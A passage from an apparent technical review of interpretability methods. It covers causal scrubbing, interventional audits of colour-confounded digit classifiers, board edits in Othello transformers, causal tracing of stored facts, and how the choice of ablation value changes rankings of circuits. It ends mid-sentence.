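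Because causal scrubbing leaves out behaviour-changing swaps, it can accept a hypothesis that gives a component a role it doesn't have. Suppose a researcher wrongly lists an idle attention head as a second place where the parenthesis checker compares counts. Scrubbing exchanges the head's output between strings that agree on the counts. Nothing uses that output, so the loss stays the same and the hypothesis passes. To catch the mistake, the researcher has to reclassify the head as unimportant and see whether the score falls. Chan and colleagues ran this kind of check on head 0.0, which supposedly supplies the depth information to heads 1.0 and 2.0. When they allowed any donor for its output, the score fell from 88% to 84%. The drop is evidence that the head matters on those paths, but it doesn't show that a donor with a different count would change the network's answer in the way the hypothesis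 predicts.

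## Unnatural combinations that separate rival hypotheses

Causal scrubbing cannot separate features that agree on every input, like A and B in the earlier example, so a researcher has to create cases where they disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, did this for 50 image classifiers small enough to check exhaustively. In a 2022 experiment on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, researchers edited the model's activations to match boards that no legal game can reach.

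### Three digits in red or green ink

Each image in the classification task shows three handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The first is a pointer, and the other two are the left and right digits. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is 7 and the right digit is 9, the label is 1.

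Every digit is either red or green. Color is irrelevant to the intended rule, but in every image the auditor has, large digits are red and small digits are green.

Inside each classifier, a separate small network processes each digit and outputs a single bit, and a final block computes the label from the three bits. The intended explanation is that each bit reports its digit's size. Three other explanations fit the available images just as well:

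| What the bit depends on | Small green | Small red | Large green | Large red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (intended) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both (1 only if large and red) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either (1 if large or red) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The auditor records 5,000 images along with the classifier's bits and outputs. These records show how the final block combines the bits, and the auditor can use them to fill in the first and last columns of the table. The middle columns remain unknown because small red digits and large green digits never appear. Each of the three digits still has four possibilities, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate explanations remain.

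Khanzadeh and colleagues built three kinds of network. Twenty *trained* networks learned the task from images in which ink matched size for 100%, 99%, 90% or 50% of digits, with five networks at each percentage. The researchers had to discover what these networks' bits depended on. They trained each bit in 20 *planted* networks to follow a randomly chosen row of the table, so they knew which explanation the audit should find. Ten *bypass* networks had a route around the pointer's bit, which let the researchers test what happens when all 64 candidates are wrong.

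### What the intended explanation gets wrong

An intervention starts from one of the observed images. The auditor can recolour a digit, swap it for a digit of the other size in the same ink, or overwrite a bit inside the network with its value on another input. Interventions are measured by the number of variables they change, so recolouring the pointer and swapping the left digit counts as 2. Of the possible image edits, 6 change one variable and 15 change two.

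The five networks trained on images where ink always matched size classify all new images of the observed kind correctly. The intended explanation predicts all of those outputs, but it mispredicts the output for 52% of the image edits that cost at most 2, which is no better than chance. These networks' bits depend on ink.

The 52% follows from the task. The size explanation and the ink explanation predict different outputs for 12 of the 21 edits when the left and right digits differ in size, and for 10 of the 21 when they are the same size. The two situations are about equally common, so the average is 52%. The intended explanation does much better on networks trained with some mismatched ink, with error rates of 6% when 99% of digits matched and about 1% when 90% or fewer did.

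### Why a longer log doesn't help

A larger log of the same kind of image cannot fix this. Let $V_0$ be the set of candidates that fit the log, $P^*$ the correct one, and $\hat P$ the one an auditor picks after studying the log. Let $R_r(P,P')$ be the share of interventions costing at most $r$ for which $P$ and $P'$ predict different outputs. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{P^*\in V_0}\mathbb{E}\,R_r(\hat P,P^*)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{P,P'\in V_0}R_r(P,P')$$

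The proof starts with two candidates that disagree on a share $\delta$ of the interventions. Both would have produced the same log, so the auditor's choice cannot depend on which of them is correct. Wherever the two disagree, the auditor's choice must disagree with at least one of them. Its error rates against the two therefore add up to at least $\delta$, so one of them must be at least $\delta/2$.

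In the digit task, the two most different candidates disagree on 16 of the 21 image edits if the left and right digits differ in size, and on 14 if they don't. Halving those shares gives 38% and 33%, which average to the reported lower bound of 36% over the observed images.

This bound holds if the auditor sees only images in which ink matches size, however many there are, all 64 candidates remain possible, and the 21 edits count equally. It is a worst-case bound, so it applies to *some* network consistent with the log. An auditor who happened to guess "ink" for the five networks above would make no errors on them, but would have no reason from the log to prefer that guess.

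### Eliminating candidates

*Interventional Separation Selection* (ISS), the procedure that Khanzadeh and colleagues propose, chooses edits that divide the candidates:

1. Find the interventions within a cost limit $R$ for which the remaining candidates predict different outputs.
2. Run the cheapest one, preferring an even split if several cost the same.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
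4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every intervention within the limit.

Some edits have to be made in pairs. If the pointer selects the right digit, editing the left digit doesn't affect the output unless another edit changes the pointer's bit. On one such image, ISS audited a network that depends on ink and one that depends on size. The two networks gave opposite outputs for each of the first four edits. ISS then recoloured the pointer for the ink network and replaced it with a digit of the other size for the size network, because those edits would make each network's output depend on the left digit.

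With a cost limit of 2 and image edits only, ISS never needed more than six interventions, the fewest any method can guarantee with 64 candidates and two outcomes per test. These interventions changed an average of 8.6 variables in total, compared with 25.9 when edits were chosen at random with the same stopping rule.

When ISS stops, it certifies that every remaining candidate predicts the network's output on *all* interventions within the limit, including untested ones. Six tests can thus cover 21 edits. The guarantee holds because ISS never discards the correct candidate, which makes no wrong predictions, and every other remaining candidate agrees with it. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention and found no failures in the 53,496 runs where the correct explanation was among the 64 candidates.

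The bypass networks violate that condition. The pointer's bit encodes size, but the final block ignores it and uses a second encoder of the pointer, whose output depends on ink. ISS correctly predicts how these networks respond when it can only edit images, but it makes errors when it can also overwrite bits. All 64 candidates predict that flipping the pointer's bit changes which digit is selected, so testing that prediction cannot help ISS choose between them. When ISS flips the bit to select the other digit, nothing changes, and it treats the result as coming from that digit. At a cost limit of 2, every certificate based on both kinds of edit was wrong.

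Running twenty randomly chosen interventions afterwards exposed 93% of these false certificates. Random choice is wasteful when the correct explanation is on the list, but it can test assumptions that every listed explanation shares.

The audit supports using unnatural *inputs* more directly than unnatural activations. A small red digit is an image that anyone can draw, and the network computes its own activations for it. Even overwriting the bits creates no new combination, because ordinary images already produce all eight combinations of three bits. Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a representation spread over many neurons would first require a learned alignment. Their results therefore don't show whether it is safe to write a new combination into a large residual stream.

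### Editing the board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the sequence of squares played, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

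The researchers then looked for the board with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A probe with one hidden layer, trained on activations after the seventh layer, misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In the bypass networks, for example, a probe would correctly report that the pointer's bit encodes size. Li and colleagues therefore edited the board and watched the predicted moves. They kept the probe fixed and changed the activation $x$ by gradient descent until the probe reported the board they wanted, $B'$:

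$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L\big(p(x),B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal L$ is its error relative to $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each test changed one square, only at the last token position.

Later layers can undo such an edit because attention brings in information about the real game from earlier positions. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen layer onwards, and starting at the fourth worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that hadn't yet formed a reliable representation of the board, while starting much later left too few layers to turn the new board into new moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing a single layer still helped, though less.

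Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits to boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 to boards it can't. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The baseline is the same count for the model's unedited predictions, still checked against the edited board.

| Edited board | Average errors, no edit | Average errors, with edit |
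|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each illegal move in the top $N$ also pushes out a legal one, so it counts twice, and an average of 0.06 means about three illegal moves per 100 boards. The edits worked at least as well on unreachable boards. However, the two sets contain different positions, so the small gap in results doesn't show that unreachable boards are easier.

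This is hard to explain if the model has only memorised which moves go with which boards. It fits the account summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the model updates a representation of the board and then computes the legal moves from it.

However, each of these unreachable boards differs from a real position in only one square. Whether a move is legal depends on the lines running out from its square, and an unreachable board may still consist mostly of lines that are common in training. The result is therefore good evidence that the model combines familiar local patterns in new ways, but weaker evidence that it would work on an arbitrary arrangement of discs.

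The word "reachable" also describes the board, not the activation. After both sets of edits, the earlier token positions still hold a record of the real game, which led to a different board. Gradient descent is only used to change the probe's output, and nothing keeps the new activation close to one the model would produce naturally. Even states in the reachable set may therefore be unnatural in the conditional sense.

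### What later work found about the board

Li and colleagues thought the board representation was nonlinear because linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. A follow-up on the same trained model, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe does work if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board from simpler information. A linear probe is much less able to do this, and edits along the linear directions changed the predicted moves in the same way.

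More recent probing results support the claim that the models represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probe accuracy with how much of the board one could predict without computing any flips, and found the strongest support when squares were coded as "mine" and "yours". Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can also separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of rule violation.

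None of this shows when an edited board will control the output. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) tested this by training the same transformer design on four versions of Othello. Each edit changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves. They tried three ways of writing the new board into the activations. Two steered the existing activation, one with a linear probe and the other with a nonlinear probe. The third used an *inverse map*, a small network that predicts an activation from a board, and replaced the original activation with the prediction.

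The score counts only squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. It runs from −1, when the predictions match the original board, to +1, when they match the edited one.

| Rules | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Place next to your own disc; discs flip | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Place next to your own disc; no flips | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
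| Standard placement; no flips | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Under standard rules, all three methods worked on both reachable and unreachable boards, which supports the 2022 result with new models and different editing methods. But the methods did not have the same success under simpler rules, even though a probe can decode the board in all four versions.

In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so each square only ever holds one colour. A probe recovers that board perfectly, even from an untrained network. The model can predict every move without representing colour separately from position. The correlation is perfect, as with the red and green digits, but here the edited state has no trained meaning, because nothing in training shows what should happen if a disc had the other colour.

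### Success counts for more than failure

An edit to an unreachable state can fail because the hypothesis is false, because training never shaped the network's response to that state, because the editing method wrote the state badly, or because later layers restored the original information.

In the version with adjacent placement and no flips, the model could respond correctly to the edited boards, even though no game can reach any of them. All three methods failed in the main test, but when Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map to a single point in the game, its score rose to +0.86. The earlier failures therefore came from the editing method rather than from the model being unable to handle such boards.

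Steering can fail even when the edited state is natural. Brodjian and colleagues also trained models on a simulated world of moving discs, where every edited position was valid. Steering with probes failed for continuous positions, while the inverse map succeeded. In their view, a failed steering edit shows only that the probe doesn't provide control over the model.

A successful edit can be much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit to an unreachable board succeeds 5% of the time if the model has no general mechanism, and only 50% of the time if it has one, because editing methods are unreliable. A success then multiplies the odds of a general mechanism by 10, while a failure only about halves them (0.50/0.95).

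This works only if the intervention is unlikely to succeed without the proposed mechanism. That may not hold, because an intervention can also succeed through computation the model never otherwise uses. The Othello edits are less prone to this problem than DAS because their probes and inverse maps are trained only on how activations correspond to boards, not on the moves that should follow an edit.

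A hypothesis's failure is much more informative when a rival hypothesis predicts it. In the digit audit, the size explanation failed on about half of the edits, and the ink explanation correctly predicted the outputs on those edits. A network behaving erratically on unfamiliar images would be unlikely to match one simple rule every time. If neither explanation had worked, we would have learned little about either from the mismatched digits.

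The generality of the claim also matters. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models with move sequences designed to elicit illegal predictions. Models trained on a large collection of online games seemed reliable until the researchers began the games with random legal moves, and the attacks succeeded more often as these openings got longer. That refutes the claim that the models learned the rules of chess in general, but they may still track the board well in the kinds of games people play. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a similar limit in a transformer trained on two sets of Othello rules. On move sequences that stayed legal under both sets for unusually long, the model continued to represent the standard board, but its representation of the other board degraded.

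### Which claims need unnatural combinations

Testing whether an explanation predicts a network's outputs on ordinary inputs doesn't require unnatural combinations. On the observed digit images, "size" and "ink" are both right every time, so either is enough for predicting labels on such images.

Unnatural combinations aren't needed to show that a representation affects the output. Tests on 1,000 reachable Othello boards already showed that changing the board representation changes the predicted moves. The unreachable boards test the stronger claim that the same mechanism works for arrangements that cannot occur in a legal game.

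Unnatural combinations are also unnecessary when features are occasionally mismatched. If ink doesn't match size in 1% of the digits in the digit task, every missing combination appears within 3,000 images. Such exceptions also change what a network learns. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on 60,000 images, then checked whether their outputs followed the size rule after a single edit. The classifiers broke the rule on 50% of edits if ink had always matched size in training, on 15% if 1% of digits had been mismatched, and on 3% if 10% had been.

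Testing whether a network uses one feature and not the other requires an unnatural combination only when the two features always agree in the data. In that case, it is safer to break the correlation in the input, as with a small red digit, because the network's own early layers then compute every activation that follows. This isn't possible for unreachable Othello boards, because no legal sequence of moves leads to one. A researcher has to write such a board into the activations, and the rest of the network's state still reflects the moves of a different game.

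## Locating stored facts with noise, matched prompts and optimised constants

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have stored the landmark's city somewhere in its weights. To find which parts of the model supply the city, researchers corrupt the landmark's name at the input, then test which activations from the uncorrupted run restore the answer. They have corrupted the name by adding random noise, swapping in another landmark, or substituting a constant chosen by an optimiser. The three methods give broadly similar results for the route from name to city, but differ in how narrowly they locate the fact along it.

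### Adding noise to the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the noise version under the name *causal tracing*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. Each prompt needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every activation.
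2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") and lets the model compute the rest.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but writes one saved activation back in, at a single layer and token position.

The *indirect effect* of that site is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

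where $o$ is the correct next token.

The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and Meng and colleagues drew it ten times for each prompt. It cut the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual-stream vector helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model is about to output its answer there. At the subject token, the average effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points in layer 15, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

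Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of feed-forward blocks and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one layer's output generally had almost no effect.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the clean residual stream at the last subject token while holding the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers still worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead caused no such change. They concluded that middle-layer feed-forward blocks take in an encoding of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

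The pattern held across several changes to the noise. Uniform noise and noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings gave smaller effects, but these were still large enough to trace. Noise a third as strong barely changed the output. Two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, gave similar traces. But all of these variants still give the model a corrupted subject. Testing whether the noise itself shaped the result requires replacing the subject with a different, uncorrupted one.

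### Swapping in another subject

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) made that comparison with matched prompts. It used 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", selected so that the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. The corrupted run is then an ordinary run on the other prompt.

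Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, produced an effect with a clear peak around layer 16 when noise was used, close to the original finding, but hardly any peak with matched prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. The smaller GPT-2 large showed a similar gap.

Restoring several layers together also raises the peak. With noise, restoring a window of five layers gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of restoring each layer separately. For windows of three and ten layers, the factors were 1.40 and 1.59. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may keep corrupted information out of the layers it covers, or that several layers may do jointly what none can do alone. In either case, the result measures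 the effect of the whole window, not of its central layer.

Along the other dimension, token position, matched prompts favour the original claim more than noise does. Zhang and Nanda added up the feed-forward effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
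|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |

The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. With noise, the effect on this metric is larger at the middle tokens than at the last one, so the choice of metric matters here as much as the choice of corruption.

Restored activations compete with a garbled subject after noise, but after a swap they compete with a readable Kinkakuji Temple, whose activations still favour Kyoto. A site could therefore supply "Paris" in both cases but recover less of it after a swap. So the missing layer peak doesn't necessarily mean that noise exaggerates, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it does. The gap also reverses when GPT-J adds or subtracts, where swapping the numbers gives a peak up to four times as sharp as noise does. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agree.

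The evidence that noise disturbs the model comes from another task and a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In this *indirect object identification* task, *name mover* heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, and *S-inhibition* heads largely determine which name the name mover heads attend to. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". The change to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.

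On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. The swap preserves this pattern with the two names reversed. With noise, the heads give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. This split alone doesn't show a malfunction, since a model that can't tell which name is repeated could reasonably attend to both. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values is a better test. After a swap, this restores the full logit difference (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery). After noise, it recovers only 0.49, and the name movers' attention doesn't return to normal. So the noise must also reach the output by some route these heads don't control. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and they didn't run this test on factual recall.

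They also compared the methods on completing a date range, where the second year must be later than the first. Noise and matched prompts identified mostly different attention heads, and the heads found with matched prompts were closer to those found in earlier circuit studies. This agreement is only limited evidence for matched prompts, because they changed the first year to one ending in "01", as the earlier work had done.

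### What a matched prompt holds fixed

As in the earlier example of the two political leaders, patching can't detect what the prompts share. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple prompts ask about the same relation, and both subjects are landmarks. A block that recognises landmarks, or a head that responds to "is in the city of" by raising the logits of cities in general, may be essential to answering "Paris" and still show no effect when patched. Noise on the subject also leaves the relation intact, but it can remove the information that the subject is a landmark, so it tests more of the computation.

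In the sentence about John and Mary, the choice of which token to change affects which heads are detected. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four known S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they left that token alone and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads. Both results are correct, but each shows only part of the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of token where the task allows it.

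For some questions, no matched prompt exists. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so patching would write the activation for "a" over the one for "city". Reordering two sentences causes the same problem. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback in such cases.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a replacement that needs no second prompt. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without a given component. Replacing the component's activation can hurt performance in two ways, and only the harm from the first reflects what the component contributed. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers need. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state it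 never encountered in training.

Spoofing can occur even when the inserted value is natural. Suppose a classifier depends entirely on one component to tell two equally common inputs apart, and always gives its answer a probability of 1. Without the component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. Replacing the component's activation with the one from the other input makes the classifier give the wrong label a probability of 1, so its loss is infinite.

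*Optimal ablation* replaces the component's activation $A(x)$ with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with $A$ set to $a$, $\mathcal D$ is the set of inputs under study, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and optimise it by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about which input the model is processing.

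The result can't be worse than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zeros and means are constants themselves. A random donor supplies a mixture of constants that doesn't depend on the input, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, and an average is never below the minimum. The ordering is therefore guaranteed if the optimiser finds the best constant. The size of the gap is an empirical matter, which Li and Janson measured for all 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the task of identifying the indirect object:

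| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Random donor | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Matched prompt (new names) | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |

On this task, most of the damage from zeros, means and random donors isn't due to missing information. Random donors do worse than means partly because the task uses several sentence templates, so a donor often has a different word at the same position.

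The last two rows are nearly equal for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high with matched prompts, so a few components must account for most of that difference. The guarantee doesn't cover matched prompts, whose replacement values depend on the input and may contain information about it.

### Natural values and hidden importance

The best constant can be natural or unnatural, because the formula for choosing it doesn't favour values close to natural activations. In the earlier example, where a component outputs −1 or +1 and a later layer squares the result, the best constants are −1 and +1, which the component does produce. If the later layer passes the value on unchanged and the loss is squared error, the best constant is 0, which the component never produces. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under squared error whenever the rest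 of the model is linear in the component's output.

They don't regard this as a defect. The other neurons in a layer usually almost determine the value of any one neuron, so replacing that value with nearly any other creates a combination the model has never produced. They consider an unnatural value harmless if later layers process it the same way as the original.

A more serious worry is that optimising the constant may make an important component look unimportant. In the dropout example from the causal scrubbing work, setting module M2 to zero makes the model switch to a backup, while using a value from a random donor doesn't. Optimal ablation allows any constant, including zero. Zero keeps the loss low, so the optimiser will tend to find it, and M2 will look unimportant.

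Whether this is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. Li and Janson set out to measure how well the model can perform without M2, and it can perform well. They also argue that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in models trained with dropout. But a researcher who wants to know what the model does on ordinary inputs would get the wrong answer.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimised constants may bring out mechanisms the model wasn't using. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because redundancy wastes capacity. Later layers compensated in the Hydra Effect experiments, which gives some reason to doubt this. Li and Janson also found that optimised constants couldn't make randomly chosen circuits perform like selected ones. This rules out the worry that constants can produce the behaviour from almost any components,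 but not the possibility that they activate a specific backup mechanism.

A high loss is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. If the loss stays high with the best constant that a thorough search can find, the component almost certainly carries information the model needs. If the loss is low, the component may be irrelevant, something else may have taken over its role, or the component may output the same vector on every input, which the constant reproduces.

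### Tracing facts with the best constant

For factual recall, Li and Janson kept the three runs of causal tracing but replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. They used GPT-2 XL and prompts it completes correctly, training the constants on 60% of the data and testing on the rest. Their score is the share of lost probability that a restored site recovers:

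$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\max(0,\;p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{restored}})}{\mathbb{E}\,p_{\text{clean}}-\mathbb{E}\,p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

with negative values counted as zero.

On the test prompts, the model gave the correct token an average probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered this to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%. The constant had the larger effect, even though it was designed to do little damage, because noise doesn't erase the subject. If embeddings are spread roughly evenly in all directions, adding noise with three times their standard deviation still leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original. That is a strong resemblance in a space of 1,600 dimensions, where unrelated directions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

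| Outputs restored, five neighbouring layers at a time | Noise | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the prompt's last token, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the prompt's last token, average for windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Feed-forward blocks at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Feed-forward blocks at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

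For attention, the constant gives sharper results. The best window covers layers 30 to 34, but layers 30, 32 and 34 each recover more than 8% on their own, so windows aren't always necessary. Part of the contrast comes from the procedure, however, because Li and Janson train a separate constant for each site to make the output as close to normal as possible once that site is restored. This favours high peaks. The low scores are harder to dismiss, because the constants for those sites were also trained to help them restore the output.

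The feed-forward results are evidence against a special role for the last subject token. With noise, restoring that token alone has 57% of the effect of restoring all the subject's tokens, but with the constant it has about a third. Li and Janson conclude that the earlier tokens of a name may matter more than Meng and colleagues thought.

This result may be compatible with the one from matched prompts, where the last token mattered more than the middle ones. Zhang and Nanda compared tokens restored separately, while Li and Janson compared one token with the whole name restored together. The last token could be the best single site even if the model needs several tokens to recover most of the fact. Meng and colleagues had already noticed individual exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was the first word, "Windows".

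### What researchers use now

Noise remains in use despite these criticisms. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes adding noise to the subject to find where a model stores a fact. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles both text and speech, where even the subject's tokens are hard to find in the audio. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through only a few of many feed-forward "experts". It keeps the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings but scores the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. It also selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, which guards against choosing layers that scored highly by chance.

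Several of these newer studies find much the same route as Meng and colleagues. For questions with more than one answer, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) finds that early feed-forward blocks matter most at the subject, and middle-layer attention matters most at the end of the prompt. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which extends tracing to facts that change over time, takes the early feed-forward site at the last subject token as established for ordinary facts. But results that share a corruption method can share its faults, so repeated findings with noise add less support than the same number of independent findings would.

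*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides further independent evidence. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The study traced facts with noise in four models and found the familiar early site at the last subject token in all of them, though the peak was weaker in the diffusion models. A gradient-based method identified the same token and layers, and knocking out feed-forward blocks confirmed the concentration in early to middle layers.

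Successful edits are limited evidence of where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one middle-layer feed-forward block and got GPT-2 XL to output the new fact in 99.8% of tests on a standard benchmark. This shows that the block can hold a fact, but the original could be spread over several layers. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store a given fact equally well. Li and Janson regard it as an open question whether localisation helps with precise edits.

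The evidence therefore still supports the broad account, in which feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers process the subject and later attention carries the result to the end of the prompt. The narrower claims are less well supported. The sharp peak around layer 15 or 16 depends heavily on using noise and on restoring several layers at once, and the importance of the last subject token changes with the replacement value, the metric and whether the other tokens are restored too.

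## How the replacement rule changes rankings of circuits and features

In the factual-recall experiments, the replacement value affected where in the model a fact seemed to be stored. It can also affect which explanation a researcher chooses. An automated search may return dozens of candidate circuits for one task, and the researcher will usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness. Experiments on circuits, and on the learned features that many researchers now study instead of neurons, show that switching from random donors to zeros often changes the order of the candidates as well as their scores.

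### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They differed in whether they replaced whole components or single connections, in what replacement value they used, and in whether they replaced activations at every token position or only some.

It then retested the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). The score is the share of the intact network's logit difference between the two names that remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced. The circuit's discoverers had replaced whole components with means at specific token positions, and the circuit kept 87% of the difference. Other reasonable combinations of settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Random donors gave lower scores than means. Replacing activations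 at every position rather than at specific ones also lowered the score, while replacing single connections rather than whole components raised it. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, with single connections and specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network does.

The score also varies widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few, the score reached tens of thousands of percent because its denominator, the intact network's logit difference, was close to zero.

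The best circuit can depend on the replacement value, and a case where the correct answer is known shows why. Researchers can create such a case by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An attention head in this transformer uses each token's position, which it gets through a connection from the input. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value from a random other input changes nothing. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

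Three automated search methods, all based on resampling, had seemed to miss part of the true circuit in this transformer because the reference circuit used to score them assumed that values were replaced with zeros. When the reference circuit assumed resampling instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

A circuit can do very well under zero ablation and poorly under mean ablation, or the reverse, without either result being wrong, because the two methods test different tasks. In the indirect object identification (IOI) case, zero ablation requires a circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that part running, so it tests only the choice between names.

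### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often the score leads a researcher to the wrong circuit. They compared circuits of equal size on 14 tasks. Four use language models with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than (completing date ranges), writing acronyms, and completing Python documentation. The other ten come from InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers built to perform known computations.

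Each circuit $S$ gets two scores. The first is faithfulness, measured on 100 validation prompts:

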